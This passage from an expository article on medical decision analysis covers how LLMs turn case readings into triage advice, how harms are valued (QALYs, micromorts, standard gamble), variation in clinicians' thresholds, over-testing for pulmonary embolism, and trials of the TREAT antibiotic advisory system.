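Studies of triage have found a similar gap between a model's internal state and its advice. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that the internal activity of the smaller Qwen model separated hazardous cases from benign ones almost perfectly, while its answers caught only 45% of the hazards. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) could tell emergencies from other cases using the internal activity of three small models as they read about the patient. The signal was weaker when the models chose an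 answer letter. These findings suggest that some misses arise when a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. But they are correlations, and information that researchers can extract from a model may play no part in its decision.

### Measuring both errors in the same units

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided having to infer a model's weights. They used problems with a known correct probability and stated the costs in the prompt. This let them divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

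total loss = loss from the probability + loss from the decision

The loss from errors in the probability is the extra expected harm from choosing the best action for the model's stated probability instead of the true probability. The rest of the loss occurs when the model's action is not the best one for its stated probability.

For example, suppose a missed case does 4 units of harm and an unnecessary referral does 1, so the threshold for referral is 20%. If the true probability of disease is 30%, referring the patient has an expected harm of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and waiting has an expected harm of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Waiting adds 0.5 units of expected harm, but whether this is an error of probability or of weighting depends on the probability the model estimated.

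| Stated probability | Advice | Loss from the probability | Loss from the decision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Wait | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | Wait | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15% | Refer | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, two errors cancel out. A test that looked only at the advice would give this model full marks.

The main problems were artificial. Each prompt contained a table of past examples with up to five yes-or-no features, and the model had to predict the outcome of a new example. The results below are for three features, averaged over nine cost ratios, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss.

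| Model and reasoning level | Total loss | From the probability | From the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
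| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, none | 0.149 | 0.017 | 0.131 |

When models reasoned in writing, nearly all the remaining loss came from errors in their probability estimates. Without written reasoning, some models estimated the probability almost as well but often failed to weigh the harms. Even when given the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that the harms implied only 87% to 90% of the time.

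Training a model to estimate probabilities accurately didn't reliably improve its decisions, or vice versa. Sun and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to decide from simulated clinical notes whether to investigate a patient further for a respiratory infection. Rewarding accurate probabilities cut the loss due to inaccurate probabilities by 0.079 but the total loss by only 0.025, because the decisions no longer fitted the probabilities as well. Rewarding good decisions cut the total loss by 0.180 but the loss due to inaccurate probabilities by only 0.035. Developers therefore can't assume that improving a model's diagnoses will improve its advice as much, or that a model that gives good advice also gives accurate probabilities.

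### Size, written reasoning and wording

The triage and diabetes studies tested very different conditions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models can use stated costs. Of the differences between them, written reasoning has the strongest evidence, because both Yamin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compared the same models with more and less of it. Applying a cost ratio means estimating the probability, working out the threshold and comparing the two. A model that writes out its reasoning can take these steps one at a time, while the models in the diabetes study had to complete them all before writing their first word.

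Size or general ability probably matters too. GPT-5.4 followed stated costs with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5 mini did not, and only the larger models passed the main diabetes test. But newer models also differ in their training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

The wording differed as well. The triage prompt asked for an action, listed the cost of each mistake and told the model to minimise the expected cost. The diabetes prompt gave a ratio in one sentence and asked for a risk category. Nobody has given the diabetes models the triage prompt, or the newer models all three diabetes wordings, so it isn't clear how much of the gap would remain. A hospital that plans to state costs in a prompt could test its own model in a similar way, by reversing the costs and rephrasing the sentence, and checking whether the advice responds as it should.

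## Can the harms be measured on one scale, and whose values count?

Somebody has to decide how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral, say 10 times as bad, before a hospital can use that number in a model. Treatment thresholds also depend on such judgments, often about harms as different as nausea, amputation and death. Decision analysts put harms on one scale by asking people to choose between imagined outcomes until they find two that seem equally good.

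### Three kinds of question

*Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives typical examples of the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Heckerman and colleagues used the willingness-to-pay question for Pathfinder.

| Method | Sample question | What the answer means | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Would you stay in ill health for certain, or take a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death? | If you can't choose, ill health has a utility of 0.8 | People misjudge probabilities and dread losses, so they refuse good gambles and the illness looks milder than it is |
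| Time trade-off | Would you rather live 10 years with frequent headaches or 7 years without them? | If you can't choose, life with headaches has a utility of 0.7 | People hate giving up years, which raises the score, and many care less about distant years than near ones |
| Willingness to pay | How much would you pay to avoid taking antibiotics for two weeks? | The harm has a price | Richer people can pay more, and answers change with the way the question is put |

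Scores from the standard gamble and the time trade-off are the basis of the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in a worse state counts as that state's score, *q*. A person's total over T years is

QALYs = q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T

Ten years with headaches, at 0.7 QALYs per year, are worth 7 QALYs. Adding the years this way is correct only if a year of headaches is equally bad however long the headaches last. Someone who is barely bothered by a month of headaches might find ten years of them unbearable. Smith and Keeney (2005) explain in *Your Money or Your Life* that doctors can use expected QALYs to help one patient choose a treatment, while economists use the cost per QALY to compare treatments for a whole population.

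Different methods give different scores for the same health state. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested 97 students in Rotterdam. Slight problems with walking and everyday activities scored 0.75 on the standard gamble and 0.67 on the time trade-off, so the loss from full health is a third larger on the time trade-off. If this state were a drug's side effect, using the time trade-off score instead would raise the threshold for taking the drug by nearly a third.

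The researchers also measured how each student weighed losses, probabilities and distant years. The median student gave a lost year of life twice the weight of a gained one. Correcting for all three brought the scores to 0.51 and 0.49, which were no longer significantly different, though both methods could still be wrong. The Dutch national value for the same state is 0.88, so its harm ranges from 0.12 to 0.51 depending on whom researchers ask and how.

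Valuing harms in money gives no steadier results. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017) report in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* that a few extreme answers distorted their results and that three ways of asking the question gave considerably different values.

### How Pathfinder put antibiotics and cancer on one scale

Heckerman and colleagues needed a scale for Pathfinder that covered both two weeks of antibiotics and an untreated cancer. In a standard gamble, people state the risk of death they would accept to avoid an outcome. This works badly for the antibiotics, since few people can say whether they would accept a risk of 5 in a million or 50 in a million. The team therefore used money to measure minor harms and the gamble to measure grave ones. They put all the questions to Nathwani, Pathfinder's expert pathologist.

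1. **Price of a small risk.** They asked what he would pay to avoid chances of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Dividing each payment by the risk gave a median of $20 million in 1988 dollars, or $20 per micromort.
2. **Minor harms.** They asked what he would pay to avoid each one. At $20 per micromort, an answer of $100 for two weeks of antibiotics gives the 5 micromorts used earlier, or a utility of 1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995.
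3. **Grave harms.** He imagined, for example, that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had mistaken it for mononucleosis. A magic pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and kill him at once, without pain, with probability p. The value of p at which he no longer cared whether he took the pill measured the harm, and the utility was 1 − p.

The same person has to set both the price per micromort and the price of the antibiotics, because a wealthy person will probably pay more to avoid either, and dividing one price by the other removes much of the effect of wealth. Nathwani's answers about risk fitted a constant price per micromort only to within a factor of two. If his true price was between $10 and $40, the antibiotics were as bad as 2.5 to 10 micromorts.

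The pill question is a standard gamble, so it has that method's biases. A person who dreads losses may refuse a pill that would be worth taking, which makes the cancer look less bad than it is. The willingness-to-pay questions don't have the same bias, so combining the two methods could distort the ratio between minor and grave harms.

### Why a price for a small risk is not a price for a life

Earlier researchers had priced large risks of death by multiplying up the payments people would accept for small ones. By that arithmetic, someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death would agree to be killed for $10 million. Heckerman and colleagues call this absurd, and they avoided it by using a model that Ronald Howard published in 1980, in which a person's utility depends on how long they live and how much they can spend each year. In this model, the price is proportional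 to the risk for risks below about 1 in 1,000, but not for larger ones, because people have limited money to pay with and can't enjoy money once they are dead.

Smith and Keeney built a related model in which people save and borrow over their lives. Their example is Jack, a healthy 30-year-old professor who faces an added risk of dying at 40. The table shows what he would pay or accept today.

| Added risk of death | Small-risk price, multiplied up | Most he would pay to avoid it | Least he would accept to face it |
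|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,435 | $6,381 | $6,494 |
| 1 in 100 | $64,350 | $59,498 | $71,001 |
| Certain death | $6.4 million | About $1.1 million | No sum is enough |

No amount of money can compensate Jack for a more than 5.7% risk of dying at 40. Unlimited wealth would add the equivalent of at most 1.97 years of healthy life, while dying at 40 would take away about 34.3 years, and 1.97/34.3 is about 5.7%.

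Intuition is a poor guide to large risks. *Willingness to Pay* discusses Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet, because with three left there is still an even chance of dying, which makes money worth less to the player. Yet removing the only bullet seems more valuable.

Micromorts are therefore most useful where the risks are small, as they are for most drugs and tests. For scale, Howard (1989) notes in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* that motor vehicles expose each person to about 270 micromorts a year. The article also works through a woman's decision about whether to have an X-ray of the arteries in her brain, and offers general curves for estimating a patient's price from sex, age and economic situation.

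### How much patients differ

Pathfinder used Nathwani's utilities in place of each patient's own, which is one reason it withheld its diagnoses. Suppose the 50-year-old and the 20-year-old from the earlier example answer the pill question. Each has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. In their answers, which are invented here, both rate delaying treatment for Hodgkin's disease as bad as a 60% risk of death. They disagree about how bad it would be to have needless cancer treatment, which could leave them sterile.

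| | Aged 50, has children | Aged 20, wants children |
|---|---|---|
| Needless treatment is as bad as | 3% risk of death | 10% risk of death |
| Expected harm of treating now | 0.9 × 3% = 2.7% | 0.9 × 10% = 9% |
| Expected harm of waiting | 0.1 × 60% = 6% | 0.1 × 60% = 6% |
| Better choice | Treat | Wait |

Surveys have found differences at least this large. *Using patient values and preferences to inform the importance of health outcomes* lists the utilities that a guideline panel used for patients at risk of blood clots. A major bleed scored between 0.44 and 0.84, a severe bleed in the brain between 0.1 and 0.51, and a clot in the lungs 0.63. These ranges may reflect differences in method as well as differences between patients.

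Published utilities for a major bleed vary enough to change the advice about rivaroxaban, the anticoagulant discussed earlier. If every clot is as bad as one in the lungs, a bleed is between 0.43 and 1.5 times as bad as a clot. The risk of another clot above which the drug is worth continuing is then between 2.6% and 8.9%, depending on the utilities used. The patients in the trial had a risk of 7.1%, so some published utilities support continuing the drug and others support stopping it.

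Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, face a similar choice. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* describes a survey of 152 patients and 164 physicians, whose preferences differed. The patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the brain. By those weights, an anticoagulant is worth taking if it causes fewer than 2.6 such bleeds for each disabling stroke it prevents, leaving aside its other effects. *Low bleeding acceptance is associated with increased death risk* describes a survey in which 173 patients in Poland stated how many major bleeds, from 0 to 12, they would accept to prevent one major stroke.

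It is less clear how often such differences change which treatment is best. *Limitations in Contemporary Pharmacological Stroke Prevention Therapies in Atrial Fibrillation* concludes that if only patients' preferences counted, fewer patients would take anticoagulants than guidelines recommend, but it gives no figure. *Making Patient-Specific Treatment Decisions Using Prognostic Variables and Utilities of Clinical Outcomes* shows that two reasonable utility functions can lead to different treatments for the same patient, but not that this is common.

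### What doctors' decisions imply

Doctors who have never calculated a threshold still act on one if they treat patients above some level of risk and not below it. Researchers can find that level by varying the risk in written cases. Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, gave glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure. They used a published calculator to estimate each patient's risk of glaucoma rather than asking the specialists, because earlier studies had found doctors bad at estimating risk.

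The average treatment threshold of the 56 specialists was a 23% risk of glaucoma within five years. The most common values were between 10% and 20%, close to the 10% that a decision analysis had recommended and the 15% that experts had suggested. But a few specialists would have treated nearly all the patients, and a few would have treated almost none.

Thresholds also differ between countries. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (2015), Ebell, Locatelli and Senn gave 200 US and Swiss clinicians online cases with randomly chosen probabilities of disease, and asked them to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in.

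| Probability at which doctors would | US | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Test for influenza | 4.5% | 32% |
| Treat influenza | 55% | 68% |
| Test for acute coronary syndrome | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| Treat acute coronary syndrome | 76% | 58% |
| Treat pneumonia | 48% | 64% |

Only the differences in the testing threshold for influenza and the treatment threshold for acute coronary syndrome were statistically significant. Ebell and colleagues suggest that the two health systems may explain them. The 76% treatment threshold means that below that probability, US doctors would rather test before treating. It doesn't mean they consider a needless heart treatment three times as bad as a missed heart attack, so converting the treatment figures into harm ratios would be a mistake. The gap between the testing and treatment thresholds was wider for acute coronary syndrome than for influenza, as it should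 be when both kinds of mistake are more serious.

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, examined why doctors' thresholds move. They gave 41 physicians three cases of possible pulmonary embolism and three of leukaemia, with no further tests available, and compared three models:

- **Expected utility** uses Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, with the benefit B and harm H taken from published research.
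- **Regret** uses the same formula with the doctor's own feelings. It replaces B with *b*, how much the doctor would regret withholding treatment from a sick patient, and H with *h*, how much they would regret treating a healthy one.
- **Dual-process** theory starts from the expected-utility threshold and lets intuition shift it.

The dual-process threshold is

T = T(expected utility) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (h/H) × (1 − b/h)]

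where γ, between 0 and 1, is the influence of intuition. At zero, the doctor follows expected utility. At higher values, a doctor who would regret a missed case more than a needless treatment has a lower threshold, and one who would regret the needless treatment more has a higher one.

In all three embolism cases, the patient had a 50% chance of an embolism. Only the risk of bleeding from the treatment changed.

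| Risk of bleeding | Expected-utility threshold | Doctors who treated | Decisions matching expected utility | Matching regret | Matching dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 73% |
| Medium | 25% | 98% | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| High | 50% | 39% | 39% | 76% | 73% |

Doctors respond to benefits and harms in the direction that the threshold model predicts. Across all six cases, expected utility matched 68% of their decisions, regret 76% and dual-process theory 85%. Djulbegovic and colleagues conclude that dual-process theory explains the decisions best, and that doctors depart from expected utility even when told which choice maximizes it.

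The comparison is unfair to expected utility, though. In the high-risk embolism case, the probability and the threshold were both 50%, so treating and not treating had the same expected utility, but the researchers counted every refusal to treat as a mismatch. A leukaemia case was also a tie, at 75%. Those two cases account for 58 of expected utility's 78 mismatches. The other two models also had an advantage because they used ratings that each doctor had given for the same case. A doctor who rates a needless treatment as highly regrettable may think that bleeding is worse than the published figures imply, and could still be maximizing expected utility with those different values.

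### Whose values should count?

The patient's values have the strongest claim to count, because the patient lives with the result. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* describes a case where doctors' values decided instead. In the early 1980s, the rate of surgery for enlarged prostates varied widely between US regions because urologists disagreed about its benefits and harms. Later studies showed that the operation made urination easier but caused far more incontinence and sexual dysfunction than doctors had realised. On average, patients wanted fewer operations than surgeons were performing.

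The argument for relying on the doctor's judgment is that patients often don't know what they are choosing between. *Patients' Perceptions of Atrial Fibrillation, Stroke Risk, and Oral Anticoagulation Treatment* cites a survey of patients taking anticoagulants in eight European countries, in which only 26% knew that the drugs increase the risk of bleeding. A preference based on a misunderstanding is a poor guide to treatment, but that is a reason to inform patients before asking them, not to put the doctor's dislike of incontinence or bleeding ahead of theirs.

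Whoever pays for care uses a different scale. Smith and Keeney give $50,000 per QALY as an example of the limit that economists use. A patient who would otherwise live another 40 years in full health loses 40 QALYs by dying, so one micromort is an expected loss of 0.00004 QALYs, worth $2 at this limit. Nathwani's price was ten times higher. In the earlier two-drug example, a test was worth 37 micromorts when only the harsh drug was available, which is $740 at Nathwani's price and $74 at the payer's. If the test cost $300, a patient with Nathwani's values would want it, but the payer would refuse to cover it. The payer can argue that the $300 would do more good for somebody else.

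That answer requires adding up benefits to different people, which a personal utility scale can't do. The pill question shows how one person compares two outcomes, but not whether one person's pain matters more than another's. QALYs allow that comparison by assuming that a year of full health is worth the same for everyone. Willingness to pay also allows it, but favours the rich. In Smith and Keeney's example, Jack at age 40 would value an extra year of healthy, comfortable life at about $498,000 if he got tenure, but $157,000 if he didn't.

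Some harms fall on people who have no part in the decision. A patient with untreated syphilis can infect a partner, and antibiotics can encourage resistant bacteria that harm later patients. A hospital with few free beds also has to consider the next emergency. A program that uses only the patient's utilities ignores these harms. But if it adds them to the patient's utilities without saying so, the patient may mistake advice meant to protect others for advice about their own good. A program could instead calculate the best action for the patient, show the harm to others separately, and let a health authority that has to defend its choice in public decide how much weight to give that harm.

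### When rough values are enough

An exact utility is unnecessary if every plausible value leads to the same action. Sensitivity analysis tests this by recalculating the recommendation with different values. Allenbrand (2026), of the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, argues in *DECIDE-Lab* that a system doesn't need universally correct utilities if it reports the range of utilities over which its recommendation holds. Patients, clinicians and payers can then see whether their disagreement would change the recommendation.

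The analysis has to vary several values together. In the two-drug example, the patient's probability of disease is ten times the threshold for the mild drug. A fourfold error in the harm of the drug alone, like the spread in the Dutch scores, would not change the advice, and neither would a fourfold error in the harm of the disease alone. But if the drug were four times as bad as the program assumed and the disease only a quarter as bad, the threshold would be about 16 times higher and the patient should refuse the drug.

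When the advice does change within the plausible range, the program can ask the patient about the value that matters most. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie provide a formula for this in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*. Let U be the utility the patient would gain from a perfect cure, C the harm of treatment, E the average utility of a treated patient who has the disease, and P the probability of disease. Treatment is better when

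U > C/P + (1 − E)

Suppose C is 0.05, E is 0.95 and P is 50%. Treatment is then worthwhile for a patient whose symptoms reduce utility by more than 0.15. A patient who loses 0.2 should be treated but one who loses 0.1 should not, even though both have the same probability of disease. Edgell and colleagues recommend the formula for conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, where both the diagnosis and the distress vary widely. In prostate cancer, tests usually leave little doubt about the diagnosis, so the decision depends on the patient's utilities.

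Asking patients about their values takes time, and for some patients it is unnecessary. For the student with a stiff neck, the break-even harm ratio was 29. Suppose untreated meningitis is as bad as a 50% risk of death, or 500,000 micromorts. Even if the student disliked antibiotics 1,000 times as much as the person who would pay $100 to avoid them, the ratio would be about 100. That is still above 29, so the student should take them.

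## Does weighing side effects improve treatment, or only increase it?

Antibiotics are the right choice for the student with a stiff neck under any plausible set of values. But a program can repeat that calculation for encephalitis, a brain abscess, malaria and every other grave disease that might explain a fever and headache. If each calculation justifies a scan, a blood test or a drug, the student could end up with a dozen tests and several prescriptions for diseases they almost certainly don't have.

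A long list of treatments can be correct. If ten drugs each bring a net gain of 45 micromorts, like the mild drug in the two-drug example, and their effects simply add up, taking all ten brings a gain of 450. But in real patients the effects often don't simply add up, because drugs interact and a false alarm on one test leads to another test. A program that evaluates each disease separately will miss these extra harms and recommend too many tests and treatments.

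### How small errors add up

Unreliable probabilities make the problem worse. Suppose a program considers 500 grave diseases, each with a true probability of 1 in 20,000. Each is treatable with its own version of the mild drug, which is worth taking only if the disease's probability is above 1 in 10,000, so the patient should take none of them. Now suppose the program's estimates are four times too low for 50 of the diseases and four times too high for another 50. The low estimates change nothing because those diseases were already below the threshold, but the high estimates lead the program to recommend 50 drugs. Together, those drugs remove 125 micromorts of expected harm from disease and add 250 from side effects.

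Underestimates did more harm in the earlier example, where the disease was likely enough to treat. When most of the diseases on a program's list are too unlikely to treat, only overestimates change its advice, and always towards treatment.

Hospital records are little help with the rarest cases. A Bayesian network can learn its probabilities by counting past patients, but Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, warn that this works badly when some combinations of facts never appear in the records. Suppose 20 past patients had a certain set of signs and none had the disease. Counting gives a probability of zero, which no later finding can raise. A common fix is to add one imaginary patient with the disease and one without, which gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%. If the disease is deadly and treatable, a 4.5% chance may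 be enough to justify treatment that a zero would rule out, although the records are the same. The network's builders can do better by starting from the known frequency of similar diseases, but the estimate then depends mostly on which diseases they consider similar.

### Scanning for clots in the lungs

Pulmonary embolism shows how far testing can grow when doctors fear missing a disease. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of patients scanned for it has risen about tenfold in recent decades. The share of investigated patients who had an embolism fell from about 25% in the 2000s to about 5% in the latest trials.

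In the United States, diagnoses of pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) rose from 62 to 112 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2006. In-hospital complications of blood-thinning treatment rose by 71%. Deaths from embolism kept falling, but more slowly than before CT scans came into use. The rate of clots in the leg veins alone hardly changed, which suggests that doctors were finding more lung clots rather than that more people were forming them. Some of the extra diagnoses were of clots too small to need treatment, and others were mistaken. When expert radiologists reread ten years of scans from one emergency department, they judged up to 26% of the diagnoses to be wrong.

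The pattern is stronger in some places than in others. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports that scans there rose fivefold between 2003 and 2015, from 3.3 to 17.1 per 10,000 people a year, while deaths from embolism stayed roughly constant. But about the same share of emergency patients' scans found a clot at the end (12.2%) as at the start (12.7%), so the extra scans did not go only to people with weaker reasons to be scanned.

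Doctors ordered these scans without a decision-theoretic program. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) attributes the scans to emergency doctors' fear of missing a disease that can kill. A doctor who thinks only about the missed case in effect gives the harm of testing zero weight, which makes every scan worth doing.

Putting a number on the harm of testing helped reverse the trend. Jeffrey Kline's team derived the PERC rule from the records of 3,148 patients in *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004), and used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set its limit at a 1.8% probability of embolism. Roy and colleagues report that the share of patients who had a scan fell from 23% to 13% in the French randomised trial of the rule. They define over-testing as testing whose risks,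 including those of the treatment it leads to, exceed the benefit of finding the disease, so recognising it requires weighing those risks against that benefit.

### How TREAT chooses an antibiotic

The PERC rule covers one disease and one decision. A harder test is whether a program that weighs many diseases and drugs at once treats more than doctors do. Antibiotics suit this question because doctors sometimes treat too little and sometimes too much. *A Causal Probabilistic Network for Optimal Treatment of Bacterial Infections* (Leibovici, Fishman and colleagues, 2000) reports that about a third of patients with severe bacterial infections at first receive drugs that don't work against their bacteria, and that 20% receive drugs they don't need.

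Their answer was the network behind TREAT, a program that advises on antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the bacteria. It is close to an influence diagram, with a module for each site of infection, such as the lungs or the urinary tract. In the urinary module, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The patient's sex, where the infection began and whether the patient has a urinary catheter determine how likely each kind of bacterium is. Recent antibiotics then double the likelihood of *Pseudomonas*, which resists many drugs.
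2. An infection causes local signs, such as burning on urination, and general ones, such as fever. All the sites compete to explain the general signs. If the patient has burning and fever, a urinary infection explains both, and pneumonia becomes less likely.
3. The kind of bacterium, the place where the patient caught it and any earlier antibiotics determine the chance that each drug will work, which is its coverage.
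4. Coverage and the patient's other illnesses determine how much life the drug can be expected to save.

The builders of TREAT addressed two problems in earlier programs. Burning, frequent urination and pain above the bladder usually occur together, so treating them as independent evidence, as simple Bayes does, would exaggerate the chance of infection. The network instead makes them all depend on one hidden cause, which in effect counts them once. The second problem was moving a program between hospitals. One of the builders' earlier programs had halved the rate of inappropriate treatment, but using it in another hospital required a new database as large as the first. In TREAT they separated facts that are much the same everywhere, such as how a catheter affects the risk of infection, from local ones, such as which bacteria resist which drugs. They also designed the tables around figures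 that hospitals actually had, even where this made the model cruder.

TREAT can recommend any of 26 antibiotics, a pair of them, or no antibiotic. It ranks these options by a single sum in money:

net gain = value of survival gained + value of hospital days saved − (price of the drug + side effects + future resistance)

Leibovici and colleagues valued a year of life at $55,000, the cost of a year of dialysis for a patient with kidney failure. Based on earlier research, they assumed that an effective antibiotic multiplies the odds of surviving 30 days by 1.6 and shortens the hospital stay by about a day.

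An invented example shows how the sum can favour more treatment for one patient and less for another. Suppose an infected patient has a 10% risk of dying within 30 days if the drug fails, and can expect ten more years of life after recovering. A drug that works raises the odds of survival from 9 to 14.4, or the chance of survival from 90% to 93.5%. That saves an expected 0.35 years of life, worth about $19,300. A narrow-spectrum drug covers 70% of the likely bacteria and costs $150 in price, side effects and resistance. A broad-spectrum drug covers 90% but costs $900. (The saving from a shorter stay is left out to keep the sums simple.)

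| Probability of bacterial infection | Net gain, narrow drug | Net gain, broad drug | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $10,650 | $12,990 | Broad drug |
| 10% | $1,200 | $840 | Narrow drug |
| 1% | −$15 | −$730 | No antibiotic |

Giving no antibiotic is best below a probability of about 1.1%, and the broad drug is best above about 19%. If the builders left out antibiotic resistance and the two drugs had the same other drawbacks, the broad drug would rank above the narrow one for every patient. The intensive-care pneumonia system had this flaw until its builders added a penalty for broad-spectrum drugs.

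### The cohort and the trial

In the mid-2000s, Mical Paul, Leibovici and colleagues compared TREAT's advice with what doctors prescribed for 1,203 patients. Among the patients whose bacteria were found, TREAT's choice was appropriate for 70% and the doctors' choice for 57%. A treatment counts as appropriate if it works in the laboratory against the bacteria responsible.

A program could also score well on that measure by giving everyone the most powerful drugs, but TREAT advised no antibiotic for 23% of patients, while doctors gave none to 19%. Agard and colleagues report that TREAT's choices also cost nearly half as much and included fewer broad-spectrum drugs. TREAT, which weighed unlikely infections against side effects and resistance, therefore covered more of the real infections while recommending less treatment overall.

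That comparison was between prescriptions and advice on a screen. To find out whether the advice would change treatment, the same group ran a randomised trial of 2,326 patients in 15 wards in Israel, Germany and Italy. They randomised wards instead of patients so that doctors would not apply what they learned from TREAT to patients in the control group. Treatment was appropriate for 73% of patients in the wards with TREAT and 64% in the control wards.

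The odds ratio was 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.29 after allowing for clustering. Patients in one ward share doctors, and often bacteria, so 2,326 patients in 15 wards provide less information than 2,326 unrelated patients would. If the true rate without TREAT is 64%, the interval corresponds to a rate of 63% to 80% with TREAT. The trial therefore favours TREAT but can't rule out that it made no difference. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013), in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT*, wrote that it had improved appropriate treatment significantly, a stronger claim than the interval supports.

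The costs that TREAT's model assigned to future resistance were lower in the wards that used it. Side-effect costs were similar in both groups, so the trial gives no sign that the extra coverage led to more side effects, or that weighing side effects reduced them.

Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the trial was far too small to detect the difference one might expect. If a drug that works multiplies the odds of survival by 1.6, it lowers a 30% risk of death to 21%. Giving such a drug to 9 more of every 100 infected patients would therefore prevent about 8 deaths per 1,000. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of patients.

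### Why the patients treated as advised prove less

In the trial, 85% of patients who received one of TREAT's top three recommendations were treated appropriately. This is weaker evidence than the 73% figure, because doctors chose which patients received those recommendations.

Suppose TREAT had no effect on what doctors prescribed. In every ward, 60 patients in 100 have straightforward infections, for which doctors choose an appropriate drug 85% of the time, and 40 have puzzling ones, for which they do so 32.5% of the time. The overall rate is 64%. If the doctors' choices match TREAT's advice only in the straightforward cases, treatment will be appropriate for 85% of the patients "treated as advised", against 64% in the control wards. TREAT would appear to have raised the rate by 21 percentage points.

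Comparing whole groups of wards avoids this, because both groups include the puzzling cases. But the comparison also includes patients whose doctors ignored TREAT, so it may understate the effect the advice could have if every doctor followed it.

The six-month results have the same weakness. They come from one of the trial's hospitals, Beilinson in Israel, which had 1,683 of the patients.

| Alive after 180 days | Control wards | TREAT wards | P value |
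|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 71% | 74% | 0.2 |
| All patients, counting only those treated as advised in the TREAT wards | 71% | 77% | 0.04 |
| Patients with bacterial infections | 68% | 71% | 0.1 |
| Patients with bacterial infections, counting only those treated as advised in the TREAT wards | 68% | 74% | 0.04 |

Leibovici and colleagues conclude that the data support an effect on survival, but the only statistically significant comparisons are those that doctors' choices could have distorted. The fair comparison, which includes all patients, shows a gain of 3 percentage points, or 30 lives per 1,000 patients. Even that is several times what the better coverage would be expected to achieve in the first month. Beilinson had only six wards in the trial, so a chance difference between wards may explain much of the gain.

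### A test where resistance was rare

A program has less room to improve treatment in a hospital where most bacteria respond to ordinary drugs. *Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* (Arboe and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of TREAT on a Danish ward for acutely ill patients. It compares three sources of treatment for the 162 patients, out of 511, whose bacteria the laboratory identified.

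| Share of infections covered | Doctors | TREAT's advice | Local guidelines, used perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past patients | 51% | 65% | 79% |
| Patients followed from admission | 62% | 68% | 77% |

A fixed set of guidelines beat TREAT, the decision-theoretic system, by 9 to 14 points. TREAT's drugs also cost more to buy and use than either alternative. The comparison favors the guidelines because it assumes that doctors follow them perfectly, which they evidently don't. But it shows that a calculation with many probabilities and utilities can do worse for the patient being treated than a good list of standard treatments.

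Whether TREAT's advice was worse overall depends on how much preventing resistance is worth. Its recommended treatments had lower assigned costs for future resistance than those in the guidelines. Covering fewer infections now to keep drugs working later could be the right trade, or the builders may have set the cost of resistance too high for a place with so little of it.

### Pricing harm to future patients

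Doctors left to weigh antibiotic resistance for themselves will tend to give it too little weight, because they see the frightened patient in front of them but never meet the future patients whom resistance will harm. In interviews in *Primary care practitioners' experiences managing urinary tract infections*, family doctors described prescribing more readily because they feared sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some thought resistance was mainly a problem for hospitals or other countries.

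TREAT assigns every drug a resistance cost in dollars, which is higher for drugs that attack a wider range of bacteria. Paul and Eliakim Raz, in *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, put the average resistance cost at $920 per patient for doctors' prescriptions and $346 for TREAT's advice. TREAT is designed to keep this cost low, so its lower figure is expected. Neither this study nor the trial measured whether resistant bacteria became less common.

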